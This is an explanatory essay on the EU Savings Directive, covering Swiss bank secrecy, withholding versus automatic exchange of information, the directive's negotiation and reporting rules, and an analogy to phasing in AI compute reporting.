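# The EU Savings Directive, the first automatic exchange of account information, and what it teaches about phasing in AI compute reporting

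## Why interest on foreign accounts went untaxed

The Savings Directive (Council Directive 2003/48/EC) was a European Union law on the interest that people earn on savings outside their home country. The Council, where member states' ministers vote on EU laws, adopted it on 3 June 2003, and it applied from 1 July 2005 until the EU repealed it in November 2015. Under it, banks in most member states told their own tax authority each year how much interest they had paid to individuals living elsewhere in the EU, and that authority passed the reports to the savers' home countries without waiting for a request. A few states had their banks tax the interest instead, and sent most of the money to the savers' home countries without the savers' names.

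### What the home tax office cannot see

Most countries tax their residents on interest wherever they earn it, a principle called residence taxation. *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits* (Johannesen, 2014) explains that this principle is hard to enforce. If a household does not declare its foreign interest, the home authority can tax it only with information from abroad.

Suppose a woman in Lyon keeps €100,000 in a Zurich bank at 4 per cent, earning €4,000 a year. If France taxes interest at 40 per cent (a round figure for illustration), she owes €1,600. If the account were in Lyon, the bank might well report the interest to the tax office. Because it is in Zurich, the tax office learns of the interest only if she declares it or somebody in Switzerland reports it. If neither happens, her tax return still looks complete to the tax office.

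People declare more when they know that someone else has reported the income. *Tackling Offshore Tax Evasion* (Gurría, 2012), written by the then head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which drafts many of the world's tax standards, notes that employees, whose employers report their pay, are far less likely to under-declare than people whose income nobody reports. The report also gives figures for foreign income. In 2009 the Norwegian tax authority took data that other countries had sent it unasked and compared the files above a certain amount with tax returns. In 38.7 per cent of cases the taxpayer had left out income that was taxable in Norway. Denmark wrote to 1,100 taxpayers about whom it had received foreign data, and 440 of them (40 per cent) then declared foreign income they had left out in earlier years. Neither group was a random sample of savers.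 Both figures also cover only income in countries that were already sending data, and the share was presumably higher among people who had picked a country because it sent none.

The EU treaties guaranteed that capital could move freely, but each tax authority's powers stopped at its own border. As a result, the Council of the European Union noted in the preamble to *Council Directive 2003/48/EC* (2003), residents of one member state could often avoid any form of tax at home on interest from another. The Council also complained that this distorted capital movements, since savers might move deposits across a border for secrecy rather than a better rate.

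The country where the bank is located could in principle tax the interest. Switzerland had a 35 per cent tax, but only on interest from Swiss sources. According to Johannesen, foreign clients usually avoided it by asking their Swiss bank to place the money with a bank outside Switzerland on their behalf, so that the interest counted as foreign. These arrangements, called fiduciary deposits, made up about 90 per cent of foreign-owned deposits in Swiss banks, according to the Swiss central bank's statistics. The €4,000 in the example could therefore go untaxed in both countries.

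### Swiss bank secrecy around 2005

Bank secrecy is a legal duty on banks and their staff not to reveal a client's affairs, and in its strict form it applies even when tax officials ask. Switzerland's version was the best known and covered the most money. Johannesen cites estimates that Swiss banks managed about a third of the offshore wealth of the world's households. *Policy and Fiscal Effects of Swiss Bank Secrecy* (Chaikin 2005) gives a wider total of 2,650 billion Swiss francs for all clients living abroad in June 2005, which includes institutions' money and a good deal of honestly declared money.

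Article 47 of the Swiss banking law made it a crime for a bank employee to disclose anything learned about a client, punishable by up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 50,000 francs. The duty covered even the fact that someone was a client, and it continued after the employee left the job. Many banks also offered numbered accounts, where only the employees who dealt with the client knew the name. The bank still knew who the client was, because Swiss banks had been required to identify their clients since 1977. A bank in Zurich therefore had the information that a French tax inspector lacked, but the law barred it from sharing that information.

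Foreign tax enforcement helped bring about Switzerland's 1934 bank secrecy law. Chaikin follows the historian Marc Perrenoud, who traces the law to a run of bank failures and a scandal. After the failures, the banks accepted closer supervision in return for statutory secrecy. In the scandal, French police caught two heads of a Basel bank with a list of 2,000 French clients in the boot of their car. Perrenoud rejects the popular story that the Swiss parliament wrote the law to protect Jewish depositors from the Nazis.

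A Swiss judge could lift bank secrecy in a criminal case, including a foreign one. But under the rule of dual criminality, Swiss authorities could make a bank open its files for a foreign investigation only if the conduct would also have been a crime in Switzerland (Chaikin 2006, *The Impact of Swiss Principles of Mutual Assistance*). Leaving income off a tax return was not a crime there. It brought an administrative fine of between one-third of the unpaid tax and three times that tax. International Tax Review's *Tax evasion* adds that non-disclosure technically belonged to the lowest class of offence, though the taxpayer could still invoke bank secrecy against the tax authority. Tax fraud was a crime, with up to three years in prison, but it required forged or falsified documents or some comparably elaborate deceit, and the tax return itself generally did not count as a document.

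The woman in Lyon was therefore safe as long as she kept quiet about the money. If she had forged an invoice to hide it, a French request might have succeeded, but according to Chaikin, the French authority still could not have used the Swiss bank papers to assess her tax. Switzerland also had 66 double taxation treaties, which are agreements between two countries to avoid taxing the same income twice, but it passed on bank data only under some of the newer ones, and only in cases of tax fraud. Most of the 82 countries the OECD surveyed at the end of 2005 had committed themselves to answering requests from many treaty partners. Johannesen notes that Switzerland was one of the few that never did so for simple evasion.

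The Swiss argued that they treated foreigners the same as Swiss residents, whose bank records their own inspectors could not see in such cases either. They also appealed to the principle that the state should trust its citizens, which has deep roots in a country that settles tax questions by referendum. Chaikin doubts that this principle has any bearing on foreigners. A country may decide to trust its own taxpayers and bear the loss when that trust is misplaced, but with foreign savers it was the French or German treasury that lost the revenue. The treatment was also less equal than this defence implied. The 35 per cent tax existed largely to collect something from Swiss residents whose accounts were hidden from inspectors, but foreign clients widely avoided it through fiduciary deposits.

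### Why a right to ask was not enough

Even if Switzerland had dropped its rule about crimes, a second obstacle would have remained. Tax authorities ordinarily cooperated through exchange on request, in which one authority asks another for data about a particular taxpayer. The standard text was the OECD's *Agreement on Exchange of Information on Tax Matters*, a model treaty of April 2002. It required the country that received a request to answer whether or not the taxpayer's conduct was a crime under that country's own law, and it did not allow refusal on grounds of bank secrecy.

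A tax authority requesting information from another country had to identify the person under investigation, state the tax purpose, give grounds for believing that the information was in that country, and confirm that it had tried the means available at home. The drafters wanted to prevent "fishing expeditions", which are requests to search through a bank's clients in the hope of finding evaders. But they asked for the conditions to be read liberally. An authority that didn't know the person's name could give an account number instead. If a taxpayer under investigation had withdrawn a large sum in cash, visited a bank in each of two countries and come home without the money, the authority could ask both countries.

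Both examples start from a lead, but the French office has none on the woman in Lyon. Her return looks complete, nothing distinguishes her from her neighbours, and the office is not allowed to ask a Zurich bank for a list of its French clients. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research network, observes that tax authorities often know too little about a suspected case to make a specific request.

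In March 2009 Switzerland accepted the OECD standard and agreed to share information in individual cases on a "specific and justified request" (JURIST, *Switzerland agrees to share private financial data under OECD rules*, 2009). Other havens signed similar treaties under pressure from the G20, the group of large economies. Johannesen and Zucman tracked bank deposits in havens after these treaties in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), and concluded that evaders had moved money to havens without a treaty with their home country rather than bringing it home. The treaties evidently worried some evaders enough to make them act, but the right to request information did little to help home countries see the deposits.

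The two methods also differ greatly in scale. *Evolving Networks* (Morriss and Ku 2025) counts slightly more than 250,000 requests about particular taxpayers worldwide between 2010 and 2020. In 2022 alone, tax authorities exchanged data on 123 million accounts under the automatic system that succeeded the Savings Directive. The counts use different units, since one request may yield a taxpayer's whole file while one automatic record may show only a few euros of interest. Even so, no authority could have written 123 million requests or known whom to name in them.

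### Two remedies

One remedy is automatic exchange. Banks report all the accounts that a rule covers, and tax authorities send each other the data in bulk at fixed intervals. The French office receives the Lyon saver's name, her account number and the €4,000 figure, and compares them with her return, without needing to suspect her first. It may also ask where the €100,000 came from and whether she ever paid tax on it, which could uncover something larger than the missing €1,600. Automatic exchange takes work, since somebody in France has to match foreign records to French taxpayers and then act on the mismatches. Gurría therefore measures success by the resulting compliance, not the quantity of data.

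Under a withholding tax, by contrast, the payer deducts tax before the recipient receives the money, as employers in many countries do with wages. In the EU's version, the bank deducted a share of the interest and passed it to its own tax authority without identifying the saver. That authority kept a quarter and sent the rest to the saver's home state. At the opening rate of 15 per cent, a Swiss bank would have deducted €600 from the €4,000, of which France would have received €450 and Switzerland €150. When the rate reached 35 per cent in 2011, France would have received €1,050, still short of the €1,600. The home state gets money with almost no effort and no records to match, but it cannot apply its own rate and does not learn the saver's name or anything about the capital.

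Savers who declared their interest had no reason to fear either reporting or withholding. In the states that withheld tax, a saver could receive interest without deduction by authorising the bank to report it or by presenting a certificate from the home tax office, as HM Revenue & Customs' *European Union Savings Directive (EUSD)* (2005) explained to British taxpayers. Someone who let the bank deduct the tax could claim it back as a credit at home. Johannesen concludes that the withholding tax hit only people who were unwilling to have their interest reported, meaning evaders. Gurría's report uses Swiss figures for 2008 to 2010 on how many savers chose withholding over reporting to estimate that, without automatic exchange, more than 75 per cent of taxpayers may not have met their obligations at home. This assumes that practically nobody who meant to comply would choose withholding, which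 is a little too strong. Reporting needed the saver's express consent, and some honest people will have signed nothing, let the bank deduct the tax and claimed the credit later. Even with a generous allowance for them, the figure suggests that a large share of these savers were hiding income.

The British government preferred reporting to withholding, and its guidance, *Countering cross-border tax evasion by individuals* (2005), called exchange of information the best way to make people pay the right amount. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had originally proposed letting every member state choose between the two, an arrangement recorded on EU Monitor as the "coexistence model". After long negotiations, the governments made reporting the goal and withholding a temporary exception.

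The resulting directive was narrow. It covered interest paid to individuals but not to ordinary companies. It applied to interest on bank deposits and bonds and to interest passed on by some investment funds, but not to share dividends, pensions or insurance benefits. Most member states reported the interest, but Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could withhold tax instead during a transitional period. Switzerland, four other small European states and ten dependent or associated territories joined through parallel agreements, and most of them, including Switzerland, chose to withhold tax. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014 and which replaced the directive, also covers account balances, dividends and the proceeds of selling financial assets, and it includes accounts held by companies and trusts.

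Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence face a similar lack of information. Compute is the work computers do to train or run an AI model, usually counted in operations, the single arithmetical steps that a chip performs. Compute reporting is a duty on AI developers, cloud providers or data-centre owners to tell a public authority about large uses of compute, typically those above a set number of operations. Without such reports, an authority is in much the same position as the French tax office. It depends on what companies volunteer and can ask only about projects it has already heard of. Any first reporting duty is likely to be narrow, because a narrow duty is easier to agree on and to run. The EU started with a narrow duty on savings, and replaced the directive with wider rules only after savers had had ten years to rearrange their affairs. The question for compute reporting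 is whether it is wise to start with a narrow duty and widen it later, or whether doing so shows those who would rather not report how to avoid the rules and gives them time to do it.

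## Getting unanimous agreement and a common start date

The EU took fourteen years to get from the first proposal for a common rule on savings interest to the 2003 directive, mainly because any single government could block it. The Council of the European Union based the directive on Article 94 of the EC treaty, which required every member state to agree, and the treaty did not allow tax measures to pass by majority vote. Luxembourg, with fewer than half a million people, could therefore block the law as easily as Germany. Several of the gaps that savers later used began as concessions to governments whose votes the others needed.

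### The common tax of 1989

In June 1988 the member states agreed to let capital move freely between them. Some feared that their savers would use this freedom to escape tax, so the agreement obliged the Commission to propose countermeasures and the Council to take a position on them within a year. In February 1989 the Commission proposed that every member state withhold tax of at least 15 per cent on interest. A state could charge its own residents more, according to an Irish government reply printed by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 1991). It could also exempt Eurobonds (bonds in a currency other than that of the issuer's home country), which traded mostly in London.

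Peter Lilley, a British Treasury minister, called the plan "unnecessary, ineffective and damaging" in a House of Commons debate in May 1989 (Hansard, 1989). Savers who disliked the tax could move their money to New York or into Swiss fiduciary deposits, where no withholding tax applied. Lilley's best evidence came from Germany, which had introduced its own withholding tax that January. So much money left the country before and after the tax began that borrowing Deutschmarks came to cost more inside Germany than outside. The German government had just decided to suspend the tax from July, and it now opposed a European one too.

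This is weak evidence about the common tax, since savers can escape a tax more easily when one country levies it than when twelve levy it together. It did show how quickly deposits could move. It also left the proposal with only one of its two main supporters, France. Luxembourg and the Netherlands already opposed the plan, and Greece and Portugal worried about its effect on the money that emigrants sent home. Britain's Labour opposition shared many of the government's doubts but liked a companion proposal for closer cooperation between tax authorities. Eleven years later, a Labour government shifted the negotiation toward that kind of cooperation.

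### A choice of methods in 1998

The 1989 proposal lay untouched for years at a time. Mario Monti, the Italian commissioner who took over the subject in 1995, revived it by tying it to a code of conduct against harmful business tax regimes and a directive on interest and royalty payments between companies. Luxembourg's prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, had told European Voice (1997), a Brussels weekly, that his country would accept no common withholding tax while others refused to harmonise the rest of their taxes. The package gave Juncker something in return, but it also allowed a government unhappy with one part to hold up all three.

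The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive to ensure a minimum of effective taxation* (1998) let each member state choose between reporting and withholding tax at a minimum of 20 per cent. The Commission explained that a single system was very hard to agree because a state willing to apply one system might have difficulty with the other. The duty now covered only individuals living in another member state, so it did not affect how each country treated its own savers. Reporting states had to report to every other member state, including those that withheld tax and sent no information back, because residents of the withholding states could otherwise have hidden money in the reporting ones.

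The Commission also changed who did the work. In 1989 it had wanted the borrower to deduct the tax, but in 1998 it gave the task to the paying agent, the bank or other business that pays the interest directly to the saver. If the Lyon saver held an American company's bond at a bank in Luxembourg, the Luxembourg bank would have to report or tax the interest. This would leave European companies at much less of a disadvantage when competing with American ones to sell bonds. But the duty depended on where the bank was, so savers could avoid it by moving to a bank outside the EU. The bond industry saw this at once, and Euromoney's *Taxation* reported its warning that the business of paying out interest would "simply migrate to Switzerland" and other such places.

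The Commission thought that the new method also removed the case for exempting Eurobonds, since institutions held most of them and the directive covered only individuals. The City of London disagreed, and its local authority, the Corporation of London, warned that the trade could move to New York and put up to 10,000 jobs at risk, according to The Independent's *City goes into battle over tax*. The British government asked for an exemption and refused to back down. Tim Jones, who covered the talks for European Voice, wrote that Juncker told his budget minister to hide behind the British objections (Jones (2000)). That is one journalist's account, but the unanimity rule does let a government that dislikes a proposal avoid using its own veto while another government is blocking it.

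### From Feira to adoption

In December 1999 Gordon Brown, the British finance minister, rejected a compromise that would have kept the withholding option. Within two months his officials proposed a different plan, under which every state would open its bank records and none would levy a withholding tax. Reporting threatened the bond market much less than a withholding tax did, so Britain no longer needed its exemption. Jones credits Brown with winning over the German finance minister and keeping French support.

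In June 2000 the EU's heads of government, meeting at Santa Maria da Feira in Portugal, made exchange of information the "ultimate objective" but allowed some states to withhold tax first, for at most seven years. Countries about to join the EU would get no such exception, which kept the group of withholding states small. The ministers' report also required the EU, before adopting the directive, to seek "equivalent measures" from the United States, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Andorra and San Marino, and "the same measures" from British and Dutch dependent territories. The Council would then decide unanimously, by the end of 2002, whether the reassurances were good enough. Luxembourg put on record that it understood both phrases to include exchange of information. Austria added that for constitutional reasons it could not yet drop bank secrecy for non-residents.

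Jones called the result "a deal for a deal's sake" and doubted that Switzerland would give up what Austria was keeping. Switzerland kept its secrecy, but the summit's agreement lasted. It replaced an open choice between two systems with a goal and named, temporary exceptions, and no government later managed to reverse that.

Finance ministers settled most of the directive's content on 26 and 27 November 2000, after nine hours of talks. Luxembourg had wanted a 10 per cent withholding tax and an exemption for investment funds (Agence Europe's *Pressure on Luxembourg in Sunday's Ecofin Council session devoted to savings taxation* (2000)). France, which chaired the talks, had first proposed a 25 per cent tax, with the withholding state keeping a tenth of the revenue (Agence Europe's *Experts of Fifteen end technical work on tax on savings*). The ministers agreed on 15 per cent rising to 20, and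 let the withholding states keep a quarter of the revenue. Luxembourg had to accept the wide scope, including funds, but it kept its veto over the final text. Its minister Luc Frieden tied the veto to Switzerland, saying that if the Swiss did not move towards abolishing bank secrecy, "we shall not move in that direction" (Agence Europe's *Fifteen reach agreement on tax on savings* (2000)).

Britain got what it most wanted. *EU Resolves Dispute Over Tax Evasion* (Buerkle, 2000) quotes Brown telling reporters, "There will be no withholding tax in Britain." The agreement excluded shares, although they were the fastest-growing part of Europe's markets. Buerkle attributes the exclusion to Germany, whose savers traditionally preferred bonds and whose own withholding tax covered only interest.

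### The exemption for older bonds

The November agreement also exempted bonds issued before 1 March 2001, because a new tax could have triggered early repayment of many of them. Many Eurobonds carried a gross-up clause, which required the issuer to make up any tax that a government deducted from the interest, and a linked clause that let the issuer repay the bond early at face value if this happened. For example, a bond with a face value of €100 might trade at €110 because it paid more interest than newer bonds. If a new tax let the issuer repay it at €100, the holder would lose €10 and the issuer would gain it. European Voice (1999) reported that market participants put the total transfer from holders to issuers at €4 billion. It added that nearly everyone expected an exemption for existing bonds, but nobody would say so aloud for fear of alarming the market.

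The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)400* (2001) gives avoiding market disruption as the official reason for the exemption. That reason justifies only a narrower exemption than the one the ministers granted. A bank that reports interest deducts nothing, so its report cannot trigger a gross-up clause, yet the exemption also applied in the twelve reporting states. The directive reflected this difference only after 2010, when the exemption could continue only for bonds that contained both clauses and only where a paying agent in a withholding state was paying the interest. If the ministers had applied that test from the start, they could have protected the bondholders and still had the other states report the interest.

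### The price of the last votes

By December 2001 the ministers had a full draft to show to outside countries. The version sent to the Danish parliament required the withholding states to start reporting after seven years (the Danish Finance Ministry's *Referat af mødet i Rådet (økonomi- og finansministre) den 13. december 2001* (2001)). But Switzerland would not give up bank secrecy. In late 2002 it offered a 35 per cent withholding tax, with two-thirds of the proceeds going to EU governments, if it had to exchange information only in cases of suspected fraud (European Sources Online's *Taxation of Savings* (2002)). Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg refused to sign on those terms because they expected their banks' customers to leave for places that still had bank secrecy.

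The ministers reached a deal on 21 January 2003, recorded in the Council of the EU's *Tax Package* (2003). Switzerland could keep its secrecy and withhold tax at the same rates as the three member states. In exchange, the three no longer had to start reporting after seven years. They would have to start only once the Council agreed unanimously that Switzerland, the four small states and the United States had committed to exchanging information on request. Luxembourg and Austria thus gained a say over when their own obligation started. Austria noted that even this deal might require a constitutional change, and made its consent conditional on its parliament's approval.

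Other parts of the package contained further concessions. Belgium could keep the benefits of its coordination centres, lightly taxed companies that served multinational groups, until the end of 2010. Luxembourg could do the same for its tax-exempt holding companies. Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal also received extensions for their own regimes. Even then, Italy blocked the whole package in March 2003 to gain ground in a dispute over milk quotas (Agence Europe's *Thursday's Ecofin Council to come back to taxation of energy and savings* (2003)). The Council adopted the directive on 3 June.

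### Why a haven may prefer to withhold

Economists had been working on the same choice. Huizinga and Nielsen (2003), in *Withholding taxes or information exchange*, treat the taxation of foreign savers as a repeated game, in which countries decide again each year whether to keep cooperating and no outside authority makes them. In the standard form of such a game, a country keeps its promise as long as

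G ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

where G is what it would gain this year by breaking the promise, L is what it would lose in every later year once the others stopped cooperating, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about next year compared with this one. A higher tax makes it more tempting to attract deposits by not levying it, so there is a highest level of tax that the countries can sustain. Huizinga and Nielsen compare that level under withholding and under information exchange, and count as better whichever comes closer to what the countries would choose if they fully cooperated. The answer depends, among other things, on how much profit banks make and on how costly it is for governments to raise money in other ways. One possible outcome is a mixed regime, in which one country withholds tax and the other reports.

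The Lyon saver's account shows what a haven could lose by reporting. Suppose her Zurich bank makes a profit of 1 per cent a year, or €1,000, on her €100,000. Under withholding at the opening rate, Switzerland also keeps €150 of tax, so the account is worth €1,150 a year to the country if she stays. Under reporting, Switzerland gets no tax, and she loses her main reason for banking there. France could in principle pay for the information. If it collected the full €1,600 and gave Switzerland €400, both treasuries would do better than under withholding, even at the later rate of 35 per cent. But the directive provided for no such payment, and €400 would not make up for the €1,000 of lost profit if she closed the account.

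The governments' actions partly fit this reasoning. They ended up with a mixed regime, as the model allows. Luxembourg's request for a 10 per cent rate suggests that it cared more about keeping clients than about its share of the tax revenue, which a lower rate would have reduced. Switzerland was ready to tax heavily if it did not have to share account information, but it offered the 35 per cent rate only if Luxembourg and Austria charged the same (Agence Europe's *Tuesday's meeting to focus on savings tax*), since savers choosing between Zurich and Luxembourg compare the two rates.

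The theory accounts best for Luxembourg and Switzerland, the two countries that did most to set the terms, and less well for other states. Judged by bank profits, Britain had the most to lose, yet it led the campaign for reporting. London's profits on Eurobonds came mainly from institutions, which were hardly affected by reporting on individuals' interest, so it matters whose money the banks are earning from. Belgium was losing revenue to Luxembourg and had welcomed the 1998 proposal, but it was reluctant in 2000. Agence Europe reported that this reluctance may have been largely tactical, because a deal on savings would reopen the question of Belgium's coordination centres. Austria's constitutional difficulty isn't obviously explained by bank profits or tax revenue.

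### Nobody starts until everybody starts

Even after adoption, Article 17 meant that member states would apply the directive from 1 January 2005 only if two groups of jurisdictions outside the EU started on the same day. Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Andorra and San Marino had to apply equivalent measures. The Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the dependent territories in the Caribbean had to apply the same measures as the member states, whether reporting or withholding tax. The preamble also named the United States, but Article 17 left it out because ministers had decided in January 2003 that American practice was already good enough. The Council had to confirm unanimously, six months before the start date, that both groups would be ready.

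The reason, according to the preamble, was that without such measures "capital flight towards these countries and territories" could defeat the directive's purpose. The fear was reasonable, given Germany's experience in 1989 and the fact that the duty covered only banks in the EU. The condition also persuaded governments for which the EU could not legislate. In 2000 the Channel Islands, which held €240 billion in deposits, had declared that they would continue to levy no tax on savings, whatever the EU did. Britain had promised to bring them in, and they later joined.

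Switzerland's agreement became the model for those with the four small states. Besides the withholding tax and the option for savers to choose reporting instead, it provided for information on request in cases of fraud or similar misbehaviour and allowed either side to ask for a review (Mondaq 2005). The terms ministers set in January 2003 also covered interest on fiduciary deposits, which the older Swiss tax had not. Switzerland signed the agreement in October 2004 as one of nine with the EU, so it too was negotiating over a package.

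The start date was harder to settle than the terms. By June 2004 the EU and Switzerland had agreed on the substance, but Switzerland would not commit to January 2005 because it first had to complete its own constitutional procedure (European Commission, 2004). Britain suggested waiting until July. Germany, France and the Netherlands objected because they wanted their savers' money back quickly, but they had no way to insist on January (Agence Europe, *Council gives Commission 15 days to clarify date*). The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 19 July 2004* (2004) replaced 1 January 2005 with 1 July 2005, eighteen months later than the date ministers had set in January 2003.

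Switzerland then set the same condition in reverse, accepting the July date only if every member state and every listed territory applied the measures from that day. Its condition appears in an exchange of letters printed with the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 25 October 2004* (2004). Forty jurisdictions now had to be ready together: the EU's 25 member states at the time, five neighbouring countries and ten territories. In February 2005, Mondaq's legal note reported no signed agreement between a member state and any of the territories, and predicted that Switzerland and the four small states would miss the date. The start date held, and *Tax Co-ordination in Europe* (Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, 2009) notes that the member states' rules took effect together on 1 July.

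The start condition protected the participants, and Luxembourg and Austria would probably not have voted for the directive without it. But it gave Switzerland partial control over the EU's timetable, and every month of delay cost the German and French treasuries money, at no cost to Switzerland. A narrower condition might have worked nearly as well. The twelve reporting states could have started on a fixed date, with only the three withholding states waiting for Switzerland. Luxembourg would have had little reason to object, since its banks would have gained from starting later. The reporting states would have risked losing some foreign deposits for a few months, but they would have received their first data sooner.

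The condition also left out some places where money could go, because it covered only the countries and territories that the governments had singled out at Feira in 2000. According to Hemmelgarn and Nicodème, the missing centres that critics mentioned most often were Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai, Panama and Macao. When ministers adopted the directive, they asked the Commission to open talks with "other important financial centres" during the transitional period (European Parliament's *Taxation of savings income in the form of interest payments* (2003)). They set no deadline for agreement and made no part of the directive depend on the outcome.

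## Identifying, reporting and exchanging: the procedure in order

To decide whether to report a payment under the directive, a bank in a reporting state had to establish whether it was the paying agent, who the beneficial owner was, where that person lived, and whether the payment was interest. Suppose a man in Cologne kept €200,000 at 3 per cent in a Strasbourg bank and also held units of a French investment fund there. The bank could have answered these questions easily for his deposit, but with more difficulty for the fund. If he had invested through a club or a partnership, the bank might not have known what to do.

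### The last link in the chain

Article 4 counts a business as a paying agent if it pays interest directly to the saver or collects the interest for the saver's immediate benefit. HMRC's *Savings Income Reporting Guidance Notes* (2010), written by the British tax authority for banks and brokers, describe the paying agent as the last link in the payment chain. If a company hires a registrar to pay its bondholders from money the registrar controls, the registrar has to report. If a stockbroker holds a client's bonds through a subsidiary, the stockbroker has to report. A bank that only clears a cheque for a customer does not. The duty therefore fell on one business for each payment, usually one that knew the customer.

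Businesses understood this definition fairly well, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2008). Governments were less consistent in deciding which businesses fell under their jurisdiction. The European Commission's *Ad hoc report on the correct and effective application of Council Directive* (2011), based on answers from every member state except Estonia, lists nine states that decided this at least partly by where a firm was managed, and five that counted only firms on their own registers. On a strict reading, a firm registered in Germany but managed in Greece could have fallen under neither country's jurisdiction.

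Under Article 2, an individual who received interest was its beneficial owner unless he showed that he had received it for someone else, such as a company, or another individual whose identity he then had to disclose. If the bank had reason to think that its customer was acting for someone else, it had to take reasonable steps to find out who, and if it failed, it treated the customer as the owner. The payment was therefore still covered even if the bank could not trace the person behind it. But this safeguard worked only where an individual held the account. When a company held it, the bank did not have to look for the person behind the company, and savers soon noticed this.

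### Older customers and newer ones

Article 3 set two standards for identifying customers. For customers who had joined before 1 January 2004, the bank could rely on the name and address already in its files. For later customers, it had to record the name, address and tax identification number from a passport or official identity card. If none of the customer's papers showed a tax number, the bank recorded the date and place of birth instead. If the man in Cologne opened his account in 2002, the German authorities would receive only a name and address, which some tax offices found hard to match to a taxpayer.

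The lighter standard had no end date. Under HMRC's guidance, a customer from before 2004 who bought a new product from the same bank stayed under the old rule. He had to prove his identity again only if he bought it from a separate company in the same group. This spared banks from writing to all their existing customers, but it also meant they had the least information about people who had opened foreign accounts before any bank reported them.

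The directive stopped newer customers from avoiding reporting just by saying they lived outside the EU. A customer with an EU passport who said this had to produce a certificate of tax residence from the country he named. Otherwise the bank treated him as a resident of the member state that had issued the passport. In one of HMRC's examples, a Spaniard moves from Britain to Iceland without getting a certificate, and the British bank reports the interest to Spain.

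An ordinary address could be hard to establish too. Austria told the European Commission that hardly any member state printed a permanent address on its passports or identity cards, so Austrian banks generally needed another document. Denmark, Italy, Poland and a few other states did not require banks to update a customer's residence when the address changed in their anti-money-laundering records. Sorting by address remained a weak point, and HMRC (2014) still found institutions putting customers on the wrong return.

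### What counted as interest

Article 6 covered interest on "debt claims of every kind", including bank deposits and bonds. Prizes on savings bonds counted as interest, but charges for late payment did not. The article also covered interest that builds up on a bond and that the holder receives only when the bond is sold or repaid. Someone who buys a newly issued bond for €90 and receives €100 when it matures has earned €10 of interest, although the issuer made no separate interest payment. Because this interest can be hard to calculate, a bank could report the full €100 instead.

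Banks had to report interest even if their own country did not tax it. Revue Banque, a French banking journal, gives the example of the Livret A, a savings account whose interest is exempt from French income tax. French banks had to report that interest for residents of other member states, though not for French residents. The directive also set no minimum amount. HMRC warned British banks that the lack of a minimum made the directive stricter than the identity checks they already ran against money laundering.

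### The thresholds for investment funds

Article 6 also treated two kinds of fund income as interest, to stop savers from avoiding the rules by buying a bond fund instead of a bond. This applied mainly to funds authorised under common EU rules, known as UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities), and to funds from outside the EU.

Two kinds of income from funds counted as interest. The first was interest that a fund passed on to its investors in its regular distributions. The second was income an investor made by selling units or cashing them in, which counted only if the fund had invested more than 40 per cent of its assets in debt claims, directly or through other funds. This threshold fell to 25 per cent on 1 January 2011. Each member state could exempt both kinds of income for funds on its own territory that held no more than 15 per cent of their assets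 in debt claims, and the other states had to respect that choice.

| Share of an EU fund's assets in debt claims | Interest in distributions | Income from selling units, to the end of 2010 | Income from selling units, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or less, home state uses the exemption | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| More than 15%, up to 25% | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| More than 25%, up to 40% | Covered | Outside | Covered |
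| More than 40% | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Above the threshold, all the income from the sale counted, including any from shares, unless the member state chose to count only the part from interest. The bank took the fund's percentage from the investment policy in its rules, and looked at the actual holdings only if the rules did not make the percentage clear. If the fund invested in other funds, the bank had to include its indirect holdings. HMRC's example is a fund with £10 million, of which £1 million is in debt claims and £3 million is in each of three other funds, which hold 20, 50 and 80 per cent in debt claims. The fund's debt claims total £1 million + £0.6 million + £1.5 million + £2.4 million = £5.5 million, or 55 per cent.

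The percentage could understate a fund's bond holdings. Until the end of 2010, the older bonds that ministers had exempted in November 2000 did not count as debt claims. A fund with 60 per cent of its assets in bonds, half of them exempt, therefore counted as a 30 per cent fund, and selling its units was not reportable. In the reporting states, it counted as a 60 per cent fund from January 2011.

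Funds that reinvested their interest left a larger gap in reporting. HMRC explained that a fund made no payment when it kept the interest and its units rose in value. The investor received the interest only on selling the units, and until 2011 that sale was reportable only if the fund held more than 40 per cent of its assets in bonds. A saver could therefore hold a fund within that limit without ever appearing in a report, and savers learned to use this limit and several others.

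Under the directive, a bank that lacked information had to make the assumption that led to the most reporting. If it did not know how a fund had invested, it had to assume that the fund was above the threshold. If it did not know how much of a distribution was interest, it treated all of it as interest, and if it could not work out the income from a sale, it used the whole sale price instead. This presumably encouraged funds to publish their figures, since banks would otherwise report too much income for their investors. Banks could also get the classifications from financial data firms.

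The directive included the drop to 25 per cent from the start, so the rule could tighten in 2011 without another unanimous vote. The drawback was that fund managers had more than seven years' notice. HMRC also gave funds until at least the end of April 2011 to reduce their bond holdings if they wanted to stay outside the rules.

### From the bank to the home tax office

Article 8 required the bank to report the customer's identity and residence, the bank's own name and address, the account number and the amount of interest. For 2010, the bank in Strasbourg reports that it paid the man in Cologne €6,000. It does not report the €200,000, although a German official who knows the going interest rate can roughly estimate it.

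The bank sends its report to the French authority, which under Article 9 must pass it on within six months of the end of the French tax year. The French tax year is the calendar year, so Germany should have the record by 30 June 2011.

Suppose his fund holds 38 per cent of its assets in debt claims, and he sells units for €50,000 that cost him €40,000. The bank reports nothing if he sells in December 2010, but if he sells in January 2011 it must report the sale, and Germany should hear of it by 30 June 2012. According to AFG (2005), the French fund managers' association, French banks had to report the gross amount of the sale. The German office would therefore see €50,000, not his gain of €10,000, and would have to ask him what he had paid.

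The directive allowed this, and even let states reduce each report to two totals, one for interest and other income and one for sale proceeds. In its 2008 review, the European Commission objected that the missing detail made the data less useful. It also thought the extra work for the saver's home country was out of proportion to the work spared for the bank and the bank's own authority.

The timetable was also slow, and a record of interest paid in January 2010 could take almost eighteen months to reach Germany. Banks in Britain normally reported to HMRC by 30 June, and HMRC had until early October to send the data abroad. Because the British tax year ends on 5 April, a British record could cover parts of two German tax years, so an official in Cologne could not simply check it against one tax return.

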